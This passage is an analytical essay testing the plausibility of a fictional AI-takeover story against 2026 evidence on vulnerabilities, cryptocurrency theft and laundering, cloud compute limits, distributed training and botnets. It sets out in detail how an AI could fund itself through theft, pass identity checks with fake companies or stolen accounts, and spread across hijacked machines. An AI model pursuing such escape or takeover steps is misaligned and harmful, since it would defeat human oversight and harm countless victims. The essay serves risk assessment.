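The rise of AI bug-hunting also produced the best evidence for George3d6's view of competition. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux maintainer, said the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By the spring of 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them. Every day, the list also received reports of the same bug from two people using different tools, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

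As a result, the kernel's developers now want anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* explains that several researchers tend to find the same bug at once, "often on the same day". Others are probably working on an exploit already, so secrecy would only delay the repair. Researchers must still keep any working demonstration private.

This is close to the world George3d6 described, in which an attacker who finds a flaw soon has company. Suppose ten rival teams each have a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw in a given week. The chance that at least one of them finds it that week is

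1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Under those assumptions, an AI that kept a flaw secret for a month would have only about a 1.5% chance of still being the only one to know about it. The vulnerabilities that governments store for years, as the commenter described, should become unusable sooner than they used to.

But George3d6's argument requires rivals to find flaws well before the newcomer, and the duplicates show them finding the same flaws at about the same time. A newcomer with similar tools would be among those who find the bug that day. Clippy also finds its flaw and releases its worm on the same Sunday, so it has to keep the flaw secret for less than a day, not a month. Under the same assumptions, with the risk spread evenly over the week, the chance that any rival would find the flaw that day is about 14%. This kind of competition is a serious obstacle to hoarding flaws, but a much smaller one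 to using them immediately.

### The PHP race of October 2026

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, put both views to a public test. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists every version since 5.4.0, released in 2012, as affected. The flaws let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in, and PHP's own severity score for them was 9.2 out of 10. The pair, known as PHP2Shell, was therefore much closer than Dirty Pipe to what Clippy had wanted.

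News of the flaws leaked before developers released the fix on 21 October. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dated the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October and the start of mass activity to soon after the fix. OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers, recorded its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October. The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.

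George3d6's rival botnets did turn up. On 23 October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that the operators of a botnet based on Mirai, a well-known program for hijacking devices, had joined the PHP2Shell attacks. Nobody had yet confirmed a successful break-in, and German, Dutch and Japanese officials had said the same the day before. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported confirmation, but there was still no sign of attacks succeeding on a large scale.

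This outcome supports George3d6's argument more than the flaws' age and reach would suggest. Experienced criminals had a remote flaw in some of the world's most common software, and most servers stayed open to attack for days, but the criminals don't seem to have got far. One reason is that attackers still have to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. Here they had to get past a defense in which operating systems shuffle the layout of a program's memory so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. Defenders also reacted strongly. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, described mass patching around the world, and Japanese banks went offline.

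The Mirai case is weaker evidence about an attacker like Clippy. The Mirai operators learned of the flaws from a leak, when defenders were already alert, and then had to work out how to use them. An AI that found the flaws itself could prepare its exploit before anyone else knew about them. Researchers at the security company VulnCheck had also already shown a way around the memory protection by 23 October.

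Even a successful attack would have given an intruder only the limited permissions of the web server's account. To control the whole machine, the intruder would also have needed a local flaw like Copy Fail. Together, the two kinds of flaw would fill the gap in Gwern's plot, at least for web servers. But developers had fixed Copy Fail in April, six months before the PHP flaws became public, so an attacker who relied on public discoveries would have needed to find servers that hadn't installed the April fix. An AI with its own supply of flaws that no one else knew about wouldn't have to wait for two to become public at about the same time.

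| Flaw | Age when found | Access needed first | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty Pipe (Linux) | Under 2 years in its dangerous form | Ability to run a program on the machine | Full control |
| OpenBSD flaw | 27 years | A network connection | A crash |
| FreeBSD flaw | 17 years | A network connection to a file-sharing service | Full control |
| Copy Fail (Linux) | 9 years | Ability to run a program on the machine | Full control |
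| PHP2Shell | Up to 14 years | A network connection to a website | Control of the web server's account |

### How long a flaw stays open

George3d6 said that exploitable openings are close to "saturation" whenever someone has an incentive to find them. Even if he were right that people find every flaw quickly, some would always be open. The average number of known but unfixed flaws is

open flaws = flaws found per day × average days each stays open.

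If researchers find ten serious flaws a day and each takes two weeks to fix, about 140 are open at any time, even though all get fixed. If AI raises the number found to 50 a day and repairs don't speed up, about 700 are open. Better searching can therefore leave more known flaws open for a while, even as it makes software safer.

Anthropic reported on 22 May 2026 that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their first weeks with Mythos Preview. In open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain, Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious bugs took an average of two weeks to fix. Several maintainers said they were overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly.

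Those figures came early, when many maintainers had only just received their reports, but progress was still slow after almost five months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's public records and found 26,153 claimed findings, of which fewer than one in ten had reached a maintainer. One record listed 202 as fixed and another listed 421, or 1.6% of the total. People have to check each finding before they report it, and Anthropic named this as the slowest part of the process.

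Many of those findings are probably less serious than they sound. Among flaws with recorded ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos and confirmed one vulnerability. In an earlier check by Carlini and colleagues, however, hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Maintainers may be stricter because they know which parts of their software an attacker can reach.

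By May, outside security firms and Anthropic's own staff had confirmed 1,094 open-source flaws as high or critical severity. Even if maintainers downgraded half of these, the backlog would still exceed 500. So for months, one company knew of hundreds of serious flaws that it had neither exploited nor managed to get fixed. This contradicts George3d6's assumption that whoever finds a flaw will use it or see it fixed.

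Some findings did go the way he expected. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had already fixed before Anthropic reported them.

After developers write a fix, it still has to be distributed and installed. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* gives a timeline for a flaw that was taken seriously. Lee reported it on 23 March, and kernel developers added a fix to the main version of Linux nine days later. When Theori published the details on 29 April, four weeks after the fix, some major distributions (the packaged versions of Linux that people install) had still not shipped an update. According to Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026), the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as under active attack on 1 May, two days after publication, and gave civilian government agencies until 15 May to patch it.

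Once distributors release a fix, owners still have to install it. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP when the October flaws appeared. OffSeq lists fixes for versions from 7.4 onwards, so a site on anything older would have to move to a newer version, which can break the site. Google added Kellermann's fix to Android's kernel within four days of his report, but phone makers still had to build an update for each model and send it out before owners could install it.

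The software industry's conventions assume that users take weeks to install patches. Researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch is released before they publish details of the flaw, so that users have time to install it. Clippy needs its flaw to stay open for only a few hours on a Sunday. Defenders who met every normal deadline would still be much too slow to stop the worm once it was out, so they would need to have closed the flaw beforehand.

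### The defenders' remaining case

George3d6's claims about the software of 2022 have not held up. Heavily examined systems contained powerful flaws that specialists, who were supposed to have found them all, had missed for decades. Some of these flaws gave a stranger full control. The commenter was right about the flaws and about the few servers, but exaggerated in saying that no economic force favored repair. Google's OSS-Fuzz project was already testing open-source software for bugs in 2022, and in 2026 Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its model to defensive work.

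George3d6's best remaining argument is that the people who fix flaws can use the same tools to find them. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Companies that used another Claude model to check their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference from open-source projects largely to these companies being able to fix their own code without going through volunteers.

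Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search a program before they release it, when no attacker has a copy. Once they fix a flaw, even a 27-year-old one, it stays fixed unless somebody reintroduces it. Carlini and colleagues compare AI to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and fuzzers did, but they are now a standard tool of defence. The researchers expect AI to follow the same course after a period that "may be tumultuous".

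Fixing only some flaws can also help more than the number of fixes suggests. Suppose an attacker has to combine three different kinds of flaw to take over a machine, and the software contains 20 of each, which gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible combinations. If defenders fix 95% of each kind, one flaw of each kind remains, leaving only one combination. If they eliminate any one kind, no combination works. The attacks on Linux that needed two to four flaws are of this sort, but Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail each gave full control by itself. A defender who fixes 95% of flaws like those may still lose.

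This depends on defenders getting comparable tools early enough to use them. In 2026 they had some warning, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies before releasing anything comparable to the public. Defenders in HQU's world get no such warning, so they would have to rely on the fixes they had already made with weaker models. Those fixes could still help a lot if defenders had spent a year using such models to remove the flaws that a first Clippy could find. George3d6's description of picked-over software may therefore fit the years after 2026 much better than it fitted 2022.

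Old routers, cameras and servers that nobody updates would benefit least from fixes to software flaws. Clippy passes over most of these because it looks for computers with graphics chips, whose owners are more likely to have automatic updates.

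## Whether stolen cryptocurrency could be turned into computing power

Clippy finds its Linux flaw only after renting a great deal of computing power, which it pays for by counterfeiting cryptocurrency. Between Friday and Sunday it has to create the coins, convert them into something a cloud provider will accept, and find enough processors to rent. George3d6 was annoyed that Gwern skipped over the conversion, though he also thought it was the one step in the story that an AI might manage.

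### Floating-point numbers in a proof

A LessWrong commenter who works with zero-knowledge proofs every day questioned whether the theft itself was plausible. In the story, the currency's proofs mishandle floating-point numbers, but the commenter said that no proof system in use has floating-point numbers in it.

To prove something about a calculation, programmers usually first rewrite it as an arithmetic circuit, a list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers up to about 78 digits long. For a payment, the circuit might check that the coins going in equal the coins coming out. Proofs for longer lists take more work to produce.

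A floating-point number consists of a limited number of digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10²³. This format covers enormous and tiny quantities, but it has to round. In the usual 64-bit version,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0,

because 10¹⁶ + 1 has more digits than the format can hold. A currency that kept its accounts this way could gain or lose coins depending on the order of the sums. Gwern therefore picked a kind of mistake that really could create money. Currencies avoid it by counting in very small whole units, such as the hundred-millionth of a bitcoin.

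Floating-point arithmetic is also very awkward to put in a circuit. A single addition takes many steps, because the circuit has to line up the exponents, add, round the result and adjust the exponent again. The commenter estimated that a proof that normally takes about a second and fills tens of kilobytes might take minutes or hours and fill megabytes, which would be impractical for a payment system.

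Gwern answered that absurd mistakes are routine in cryptocurrency. A new currency is built on copied code and half-finished libraries, and floating-point numbers could get in through a wrong setting or an unnoticed automatic conversion. Gwern noted that one currency worth billions did its arithmetic in base three, and suggested that slow, convoluted code might even suit a scammer who wanted to hide something.

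The commenter is right about this flaw, although the point about size doesn't hold for every system. The proofs Zcash adopted in 2018 stay at 192 bytes however long the calculation is. But a longer calculation would still take longer to prove, and users would notice if a payment took an hour. A stray conversion is much more likely in the ordinary software around the proofs, where it wouldn't slow anything down. A bug there could also create coins, but it wouldn't be the flaw described in the story.

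### Counterfeiting in real currencies

The commenter suggested real flaws as replacements, including a 2017 bug in Monero, a currency that hides who pays whom. Monero's developers fixed the bug before anyone exploited it there, but somebody had already used it to create hundreds of millions of coins in Bytecoin, an older currency with a similar design.

The closest real match to Gwern's plot is a flaw in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found that the public files needed to make proofs contained some values that should have been left out. Anyone who understood them could have forged proofs and created unlimited coins. The mistake came from an academic paper that specialists had been reading for years. The flaw was already there in January 2018, when Zcash was briefly worth more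 than $2 billion. Only four people at the company knew about it until the company fixed it that October, and the company announced it in February 2019. The company saw no sign of counterfeiting but couldn't be completely sure there had been none, because the payments were hidden.

Later flaws have been simpler. In October 2019 the developers of Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of coins, learned that a library they relied on had "=" where it needed "<==". The longer symbol adds a check to the proof, and without it anyone could withdraw money they had never deposited. The developers used the flaw to empty their own service before a thief could. In 2025 developers of the Solana blockchain patched a mistake in the proofs for its confidential tokens that would have let an attacker create an unlimited number of them.

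So Gwern is right about flaws of this kind, and the Tornado Cash bug is about as embarrassing as Gwern predicted a real one would be. The first Clippy would be more likely to find a mistake like that than one like the Zcash flaw, which took a specialist's understanding of the mathematics to find. That is well beyond an AI that can find only obvious bugs.

### Thefts that need no counterfeiting

Most of the largest thefts have been of existing coins. In February 2025 thieves took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) explains that they had compromised the interface Bybit used to approve transfers. Clippy's second theft, from a game company, closely resembles the theft of $625 million from the network behind the game Axie Infinity, which Fortune (2023) called the marquee heist of 2022. The Axie Infinity theft happened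 two weeks after the story first appeared, so Gwern probably added or changed the episode afterwards.

George3d6 wrote that in a competitive environment there are no "billions of dollars lying on the ground". In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026) reports that the FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. Smaller thefts, on the scale of Clippy's budget, are more common. IBTimes UK's *$327M Bitcoin Stolen in a Week as Hackers Target Coldcard Wallets* (2026) reports that in one week that September, thieves used security flaws to take $327.7 million in bitcoin from Coldcard wallets and a network that exchanges use.

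But an attacker who needs several hundred million dollars within a day can't count on stealing that much. The data site DefiLlama counted about 70 attacks on decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on a blockchain) in the second quarter of 2026, a record number, with total losses of $746 million. Two thefts in April took $577 million, according to Decrypt's *North Korean Hackers Have Stolen $6 Billion in Crypto* (2026). If DefiLlama's total includes those two thefts, the other attacks averaged only about $2.5 million each. TRM Labs says the North Korean teams run a few precisely targeted operations a year, whereas Clippy carries out two in a long weekend.

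Researchers have measured how well AI agents can steal from smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In December 2025 Anthropic reported tests of ten models on copies of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020. Together, the models broke 207 of the contracts and took $550 million in simulated money. Some models' training data might have described the older attacks. On contracts that attackers had exploited only after the models' training data ended, the best models together took $4.6 million.

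The same researchers then had two models search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so it would have made a profit of about $200. Models have quickly become better at exploiting flaws since then. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published a test based on flaws that human auditors had found. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of them, compared with 32% for GPT-5, released six months earlier. But even a model that can exploit most flaws would still have to find one in a contract holding hundreds of millions of dollars, and few contracts hold that much.

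### Selling the coins

George3d6 counted two to five conversions between a little-known currency and anything useful, each with its own checks on the customer. A commenter pointed out that on a decentralised exchange such as Uniswap, a program swaps one currency for another and nobody has to open an account. Clippy could therefore turn its coins into ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain, without showing any identification. George3d6 replied that this hadn't worked for large amounts the last time he looked, but added that he was no expert on cryptocurrency and that this was his weakest point.

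His doubt about large amounts was a good one. In Uniswap's original design, traders swap against a pool that holds two currencies, and the program sets the price so that the two amounts multiplied together stay constant. If the pool holds *R* dollars' worth of each currency, someone who sells coins worth *s* dollars at the starting price receives, before fees,

*R* × *s* / (*R* + *s*).

With $50 million on each side, selling $50 million of coins brings in $25 million. Selling $600 million brings in only $46 million, and no sale can bring in more than $50 million.

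If Clippy's target is worth $3 billion, counterfeiting 20% of the supply gives it coins with a nominal value of $600 million. To sell them for $500 million in one pool, it would need a pool containing $3 billion in ether, as much as the whole currency is worth. But Clippy sells in several places, and traders who don't know about the flaw would keep buying as the price fell. Still, Clippy can't collect more money than buyers spend, and a new currency doesn't have many buyers. The "several hundred million dollars" that Clippy has by Sunday is therefore optimistic for a one-day sale.

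Stolen ether or bitcoin would be easier to sell because those markets are far larger, but everyone can see where the coins came from. Counterfeit coins in a privacy-focused currency look the same as genuine ones until somebody works out that there are too many.

### How fast the Binance money moved

The Binance theft of 29 October 2026 is the largest so far, and several companies have traced the stolen funds. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that the thieves emptied wallets on ten blockchains, most of them within about 20 minutes. Some of the money was in tokens meant to be worth a dollar each, and the companies that issue these tokens can block any wallet that holds them. Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later.

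Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether in this way, and the thieves had about $2.4 billion in those two currencies. By 12 November governments and companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion in all, and American courts had authorised the seizure or restraint of $1.2 billion of it. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) put the frozen total at $2.85 billion ten days later, about 45% of what the thieves took. By contrast, two months after the Bybit theft, which was mostly of ether, the exchange's chief executive said that less than 4% had been frozen.

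Even the money that nobody could freeze moved slowly at first. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) cites the analysis firm Elliptic, which found that nine days after the theft the thieves had converted about $175 million of other assets into bitcoin but had left most of the ether where they first put it. Two weeks later they moved $594 million in ether in two days. Faisal (2026), in *Binance Hacker Moves $594 Million in Stolen Ether in Two Days*, explains that only part of this went through services that swap coins between blockchains, while the rest went to new wallets.

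According to iFynx's *Where Is the $6.3B Stolen From Binance?* (2026), by 28 November researchers had traced more than $600 million through THORChain, a swapping service with no identity checks, and $342 million into a coinjoin, which combines many people's payments to hide whose coins went where. The two sums may overlap, since thieves would swap ether for bitcoin before mixing it.

George3d6 was wrong that every conversion involves due diligence, because thieves put $600 million through a single service that has none while investigators all over the world were watching. But this took them a month, and Clippy would spend $600 million in 12 hours. The Bybit thieves were faster. COIN360, a cryptocurrency news and price site, cites the security firm CertiK's finding that thieves laundered 86% of the money from one major theft within a month. At that rate, Bybit's $1.46 billion would yield about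 $42 million a day, enough for 50 minutes of Clippy's computing.

North Korea doesn't need to hurry, so its pace isn't the fastest possible. An AI might also do better in the first minutes. Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* (2026) reports on a survey of 60 attacks in which thieves began moving the money after a median of 17 minutes and victims recovered 0.8% of it. A thief who had prepared every swap in advance could have exchanged many of the dollar tokens for ether in the 37 minutes before Tether acted. However, thieves already automate much of this work. Within five days of the Binance theft, Elliptic had linked it to 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) notes that Elliptic found no evidence of AI agents making the decisions.

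An AI with more time would have a much easier job. A reader of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* suggested that an AI taking over quietly could use cryptocurrency to commission specialised equipment and collect it a month later. Real launderers work fast enough for that plan, but not for Clippy's.

### Getting past the cloud provider

An AI couldn't pay Amazon for computing power with ether from an anonymous wallet. The commenter who thought general models would beat specialised ones found it "somewhat implausible" that anyone could turn a few hundred million dollars of cryptocurrency into computing power without an identity check at some point. George3d6 said that only small sellers accept cryptocurrency, and that large ones ask for documents, proof that the company exists and meetings in person.

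Another commenter imagined being trapped in a computer and thought a fairly simple solution would be to start a company, run it by email and video call, and hire people to attend any meetings in person. The commenter argued that no provider would turn away a customer for sending its chief technology officer instead of its owner.

People have already done much of this. Fortune (2025) describes North Koreans who used AI to appear to be in another country, got jobs at cryptocurrency companies, and then used their access to help with thefts. Employers normally check applicants more closely than sales representatives check customers who are ready to buy. The FBI also blames North Korea for a scheme called FaceStealer, which used hijacked messaging accounts and deepfake videos to steal $400 million over 18 months. Clippy's synthetic face and its joke about cheap webcams now seem to be among the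 more realistic parts of the story.

Some criminals also got past exchanges' checks. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that a Russian who specialises in moving money for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at HTX, a large exchange. The law was even looser for cloud computing. When the story came out, American providers had no general duty to verify their customers' identities, and the government did not propose one, for foreign customers, until January 2024.

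The difficulty is again time. A false company needs a registration, a bank account and a payment history, and anyone hired to attend a meeting has to be found, briefed and sent there. A patient fraudster could arrange all this in a few weeks, but Clippy has only one weekend, when many of the people who would approve a large order aren't at work.

Stolen accounts would be quicker because their owners have already passed the checks, and in the story Clippy can use credentials from hijacked machines. Cloud providers also generally bill established customers at the end of the month, so Clippy could use the computing power without paying for it. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run AI models, and estimated that this could cost one victim $46,000 a day. At that rate, Clippy would need about 26,000 such accounts to use $1.2 billion worth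 of computing power a day.

Providers look for this kind of abuse. DeVault, who founded the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in 2021 that everyone who offered free computing faced a "massive outbreak" of cryptocurrency miners. Companies formed working groups and spent thousands of hours on countermeasures, but the miners kept finding ways around them. So providers can't keep out every intruder, but they notice when intruders use large amounts of computing power.

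### Twenty million processors

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rents for about $2.50 an hour. At that price, Clippy's budget would pay for

$50,000,000 / $2.50 = 20 million chips.

Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had about as much computing power as 15 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that the total was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would reach the equivalent of around 45 million H100s by December 2026, and Clippy would be renting more than two-fifths of it. Most of these chips aren't available to rent at short notice, because large AI companies own them or have reserved them for years.

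Paying more per chip doesn't help much. To spend its whole budget, Clippy would need 10 million chips at $5 an hour each, or 5 million at $10. If only a million were available, it could spend the budget by paying $50 an hour for each, but it would get a twentieth of the computing power of 20 million chips. Even without cooling, 20 million H100s would also use 14 gigawatts at full load, about the output of 14 large nuclear reactors.

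The companies selling the computing power would certainly notice. Amazon's cloud business, the world's largest, took in about $129 billion in 2025, or nearly $15 million an hour. For a few hours on a Sunday, Clippy would be spending more than three times as much as all of Amazon's cloud customers combined. Providers would be running out of chips on the first afternoon, but in Gwern's story investigators connect the strange demand for computing with the botnet on Wednesday.

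This part of the plot would not work as written with the chips available in 2026. But Gwern sets the story in "20XX", and if the supply of chips keeps growing, renting 20 million of them may one day be ordinary.

The plot doesn't need nearly so many, though. Clippy's weights fill 50 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of Clippy needs 625 chips just to hold it. This gives a rough idea of what different budgets would buy:

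| Spending per hour | H100s | Cost of one day | Copies of Clippy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20 million | $1.2 billion | 32,000 |
| $1 million | 400,000 | $24 million | 640 |
| $156,250 | 62,500 | $3.75 million | 100 |
| $1,562.50 | 625 | $37,500 | 1 |

Gwern says only that the rented machines give Clippy over 100 times its earlier computing power. If Clippy previously had enough to run one copy at full speed, renting enough for 100 copies would match the story and cost less than $4 million a day. The Bybit thieves laundered about ten times that much each day. About 80 stolen accounts of the kind Sysdig described would also be enough, without any cryptocurrency. This assumes that the chips are close enough together to run such a large model, which is much less certain for the scattered machines in the story.

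The supply of chips is therefore the tightest limit on the story as Gwern wrote it, followed by the speed of laundering. The theft is the easiest part to believe, despite the floating-point mistake. In the cheaper version, money is not much of an obstacle, but 62,500 chips is still a huge order to fill in a weekend. Customers who want even a few thousand usually have to reserve them in advance, so Clippy would have to get them in small lots through many accounts without any provider asking why those accounts had all become busy at once.

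## Whether the AI could spread across a billion machines unnoticed

Clippy relies on rented chips until Sunday, and after that the plot depends on a billion hijacked machines. One critic thought an AI spread over so many computers would be too slow to be useful. Others thought that somebody would catch it in time, or that people would switch everything off once they knew. Any one of these problems could defeat the plan by itself.

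### Running one AI on scattered computers

The commenter who works with zero-knowledge proofs, and who had also written software for a supercomputer, objected to the speed at which Clippy runs in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. They called it absurd that Clippy could spread over cloud computers and come "within 5 orders of magnitude" of its original performance, meaning they thought it would be more than 100,000 times slower.

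The first delay is copying the weights, which fill 50 terabytes, or 4 × 10¹⁴ bits. At 1 gigabit a second, the speed of a fast home connection, one copy takes 4.6 days. At 100 gigabits a second, which a large data centre can manage, it takes 1.1 hours. Clippy has to finish before the researcher wakes up. If that leaves six hours, it needs to average nearly 19 gigabits a second, so the old website it breaks into would have to run on an unusually well-connected server.

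The commenter gave two reasons for the factor of 100,000. Specialised chips can beat general ones by about that much, as in bitcoin mining. Messages also take less than 100 billionths of a second to cross a supercomputer but tens of thousandths of a second to travel between clouds. Gwern replied that graphics cards and Google's AI processors, which AI already runs on, are specialised chips, and that nobody would train anything on an ordinary Nvidia card if it were 10,000 times slower than a commercial AI chip. The commenter had admitted that neural networks were "outside my area of expertise", and Gwern's answer about chips seems right.

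The point about messages is stronger, though the factor of 100,000 applies only to the time it takes to send a message. A good graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory takes about 24 milliseconds to read all of that memory. If it then spends 50 milliseconds sending its result to the next card, the step takes 74 milliseconds, about three times as long as with an instant connection.

Clippy needs a lot of these steps, however. One copy would take up

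50,000 GB / 24 GB ≈ 2,100 cards.

If the cards work one after another, the messages alone take

2,100 × 0.05 s = 105 s

for a single pass through the network. A language model makes one pass for each word or part of a word, so Clippy would need about three hours to write 100 words. In a data centre, the cards could share the work on each layer and finish a pass in perhaps 50 milliseconds. The scattered Clippy would therefore think at least 2,000 times more slowly, which is very bad but still well short of the commenter's figure.

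It could also think about thousands of things at once. An assembly line may take a day to build each car but still finish one every minute. Similarly, each card can start on a different problem as soon as it has passed on the last one. Total output then falls much less than the speed of working through each problem, provided the home connections can carry the traffic. Gwern relies on this when Clippy uses its scattered machines for search.

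Gwern's real-world examples were Leela Zero, a Go program that volunteers trained on their own computers, and an experiment in which training a small language model on scattered machines was about five times slower than usual. Both show that spreading the work across scattered machines does not always make it 100,000 times slower. But those networks were small enough for each volunteer's computer to hold a whole copy, so they are weaker evidence about a network split into 2,100 pieces.

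An AI that spends three hours on a paragraph could still look for bugs in thousands of files, but it couldn't argue with investigators on social media. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* therefore gives Clippy "distilled" versions of itself, which are small networks trained to imitate the large one. Some do a single job, such as trolling. Others, which are 1% of the original's size and 1% less capable, direct the rest.

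At that size, a copy would fill 500 gigabytes and fit on 21 cards. It would finish a pass in about a second, which is fast enough for an email but slow for conversation. Gwern also says these copies fit on ordinary smartphones, but by the story's own figures, a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory could hold only a sixtieth of one.

Shrinking the AI by 99% while losing only 1% of its ability is also very optimistic. DistilBERT, a distilled language model from 2019, kept 97% of BERT's performance but was only 40% smaller. Small models have improved enormously since then. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming card matched the best models from about a year earlier. An AI of the story's era might therefore have quite capable small versions, but they probably wouldn't be nearly as good as the full model.

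### Training a successor over the internet

Clippy also uses the botnet to train Clippy2, which is 1,000 times its size. One copy of Clippy2 would fill the memory of about two million 24-gigabyte graphics cards. Training is much harder to spread across machines than search, because the machines have to keep combining their results.

Gwern says Clippy needs several hours to exchange each round of updates, which is about right. A machine that sends 24 gigabytes over a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits a second needs 2.7 hours. At that rate, there would be time for about 18 rounds between Tuesday and Thursday, whereas large training runs normally use tens or hundreds of thousands. In the story, Clippy overcomes this limit by inventing a better training method that finishes decades of work in days, but nobody can check that step because the method doesn't exist.

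The traffic is also a problem. If Clippy ran on half a billion machines, each sending 20 megabits a second, they would produce about 108 exabytes a day (an exabyte is a million terabytes). The International Telecommunication Union's estimates for 2024 imply that the whole internet carried roughly 20 exabytes a day, less than a fifth of that amount.

Researchers have found ways to train models while sending less data. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each group of machines trains by itself for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. DiLoCo cut communication about 500-fold, which would reduce Clippy's traffic to around 1% of the internet's. But each group has to hold a complete copy of the model, so for Clippy2 a group would be two million home computers that still had to exchange data constantly among themselves.

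The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. The largest such run published by the spring of 2026 was probably Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. That works out at about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a ninth of the Taipei limit. Clippy2 would need up to 900,000 times as much. Covenant's participants contributed servers with data-centre chips, which are much easier to coordinate than other people's gaming computers.

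The commenter's objection is therefore weak against Clippy's bug-hunting but strong against Clippy2. Gwern's other answer was that Clippy could seize a supercomputer. The story includes one, a billionaire's secret prototype that performs 10²¹ operations a second. In 72 minutes, it could repeat the largest run that the Taipei Entente allows without notice. Its 500 terabytes of memory would hold ten copies of Clippy but would be far too small for Clippy2.

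The break-in is easy to believe, since in 2020 intruders took over several European supercomputers and apparently used them to mine cryptocurrency. The secret machine is less believable, at least with current technology, because it would need about a million H100s, which draw 700 megawatts at full load. Perhaps the chips of "20XX" use far less power.

### The record of worms and botnets

One reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2026 that software has been "going rogue" since the Morris worm, which a student released in 1988. By a common estimate, it infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. That is probably a larger share of connected machines than Clippy takes in the story. People noticed the worm the same night, because it kept reinfecting machines until they were too overloaded to work.

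The fastest worm on record is SQL Slammer, from January 2003. Early on, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached 90% of the computers it could infect. Growing from one machine to a billion takes about 30 doublings, or just over four minutes at Slammer's early pace. Clippy's 15 minutes is therefore not absurd, and Gwern calls it "rather sedate".

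| Network | Year | Size at its largest | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 1988 | About 6,000 | Overnight |
| SQL Slammer | 2003 | At least 75,000 | Minutes |
| Conficker | 2008–09 | About 9 million by one estimate | Two months |
| Mirai | 2016 | About 600,000 | 65,000 in the first 20 hours |
| BadBox 2.0 | 2025 | More than 10 million | Many devices infected before sale |
| Kimwolf | 2025–26 | More than 2 million | Months |
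| Clippy's worm | Fictional | 1 billion kept | 15 minutes |

The size is the harder part to accept. BadBox 2.0, which lived mainly on cheap Android television boxes, was a hundredth the size of Clippy's botnet. The largest networks also grew slowly, and the very fast ones stayed small. Slammer ran out of vulnerable machines, but Clippy doesn't face that limit because the kernel flaw it exploits is nearly everywhere. Most home devices, though, sit behind routers that refuse unsolicited connections, so a worm can't reach them just by trying every address. Kimwolf got to many devices on home networks anyway, so a router isn't a complete defence, but doing so took it months.

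Slammer was also small enough to fit in a single 404-byte message. Clippy's worm could be small too, but its copies would then have to download the parts of Clippy. If a billion machines each downloaded 24 gigabytes, the total would be 24 exabytes, more than the world's internet traffic on a normal day. Even one gigabyte each would add about 5% to a normal day's traffic.

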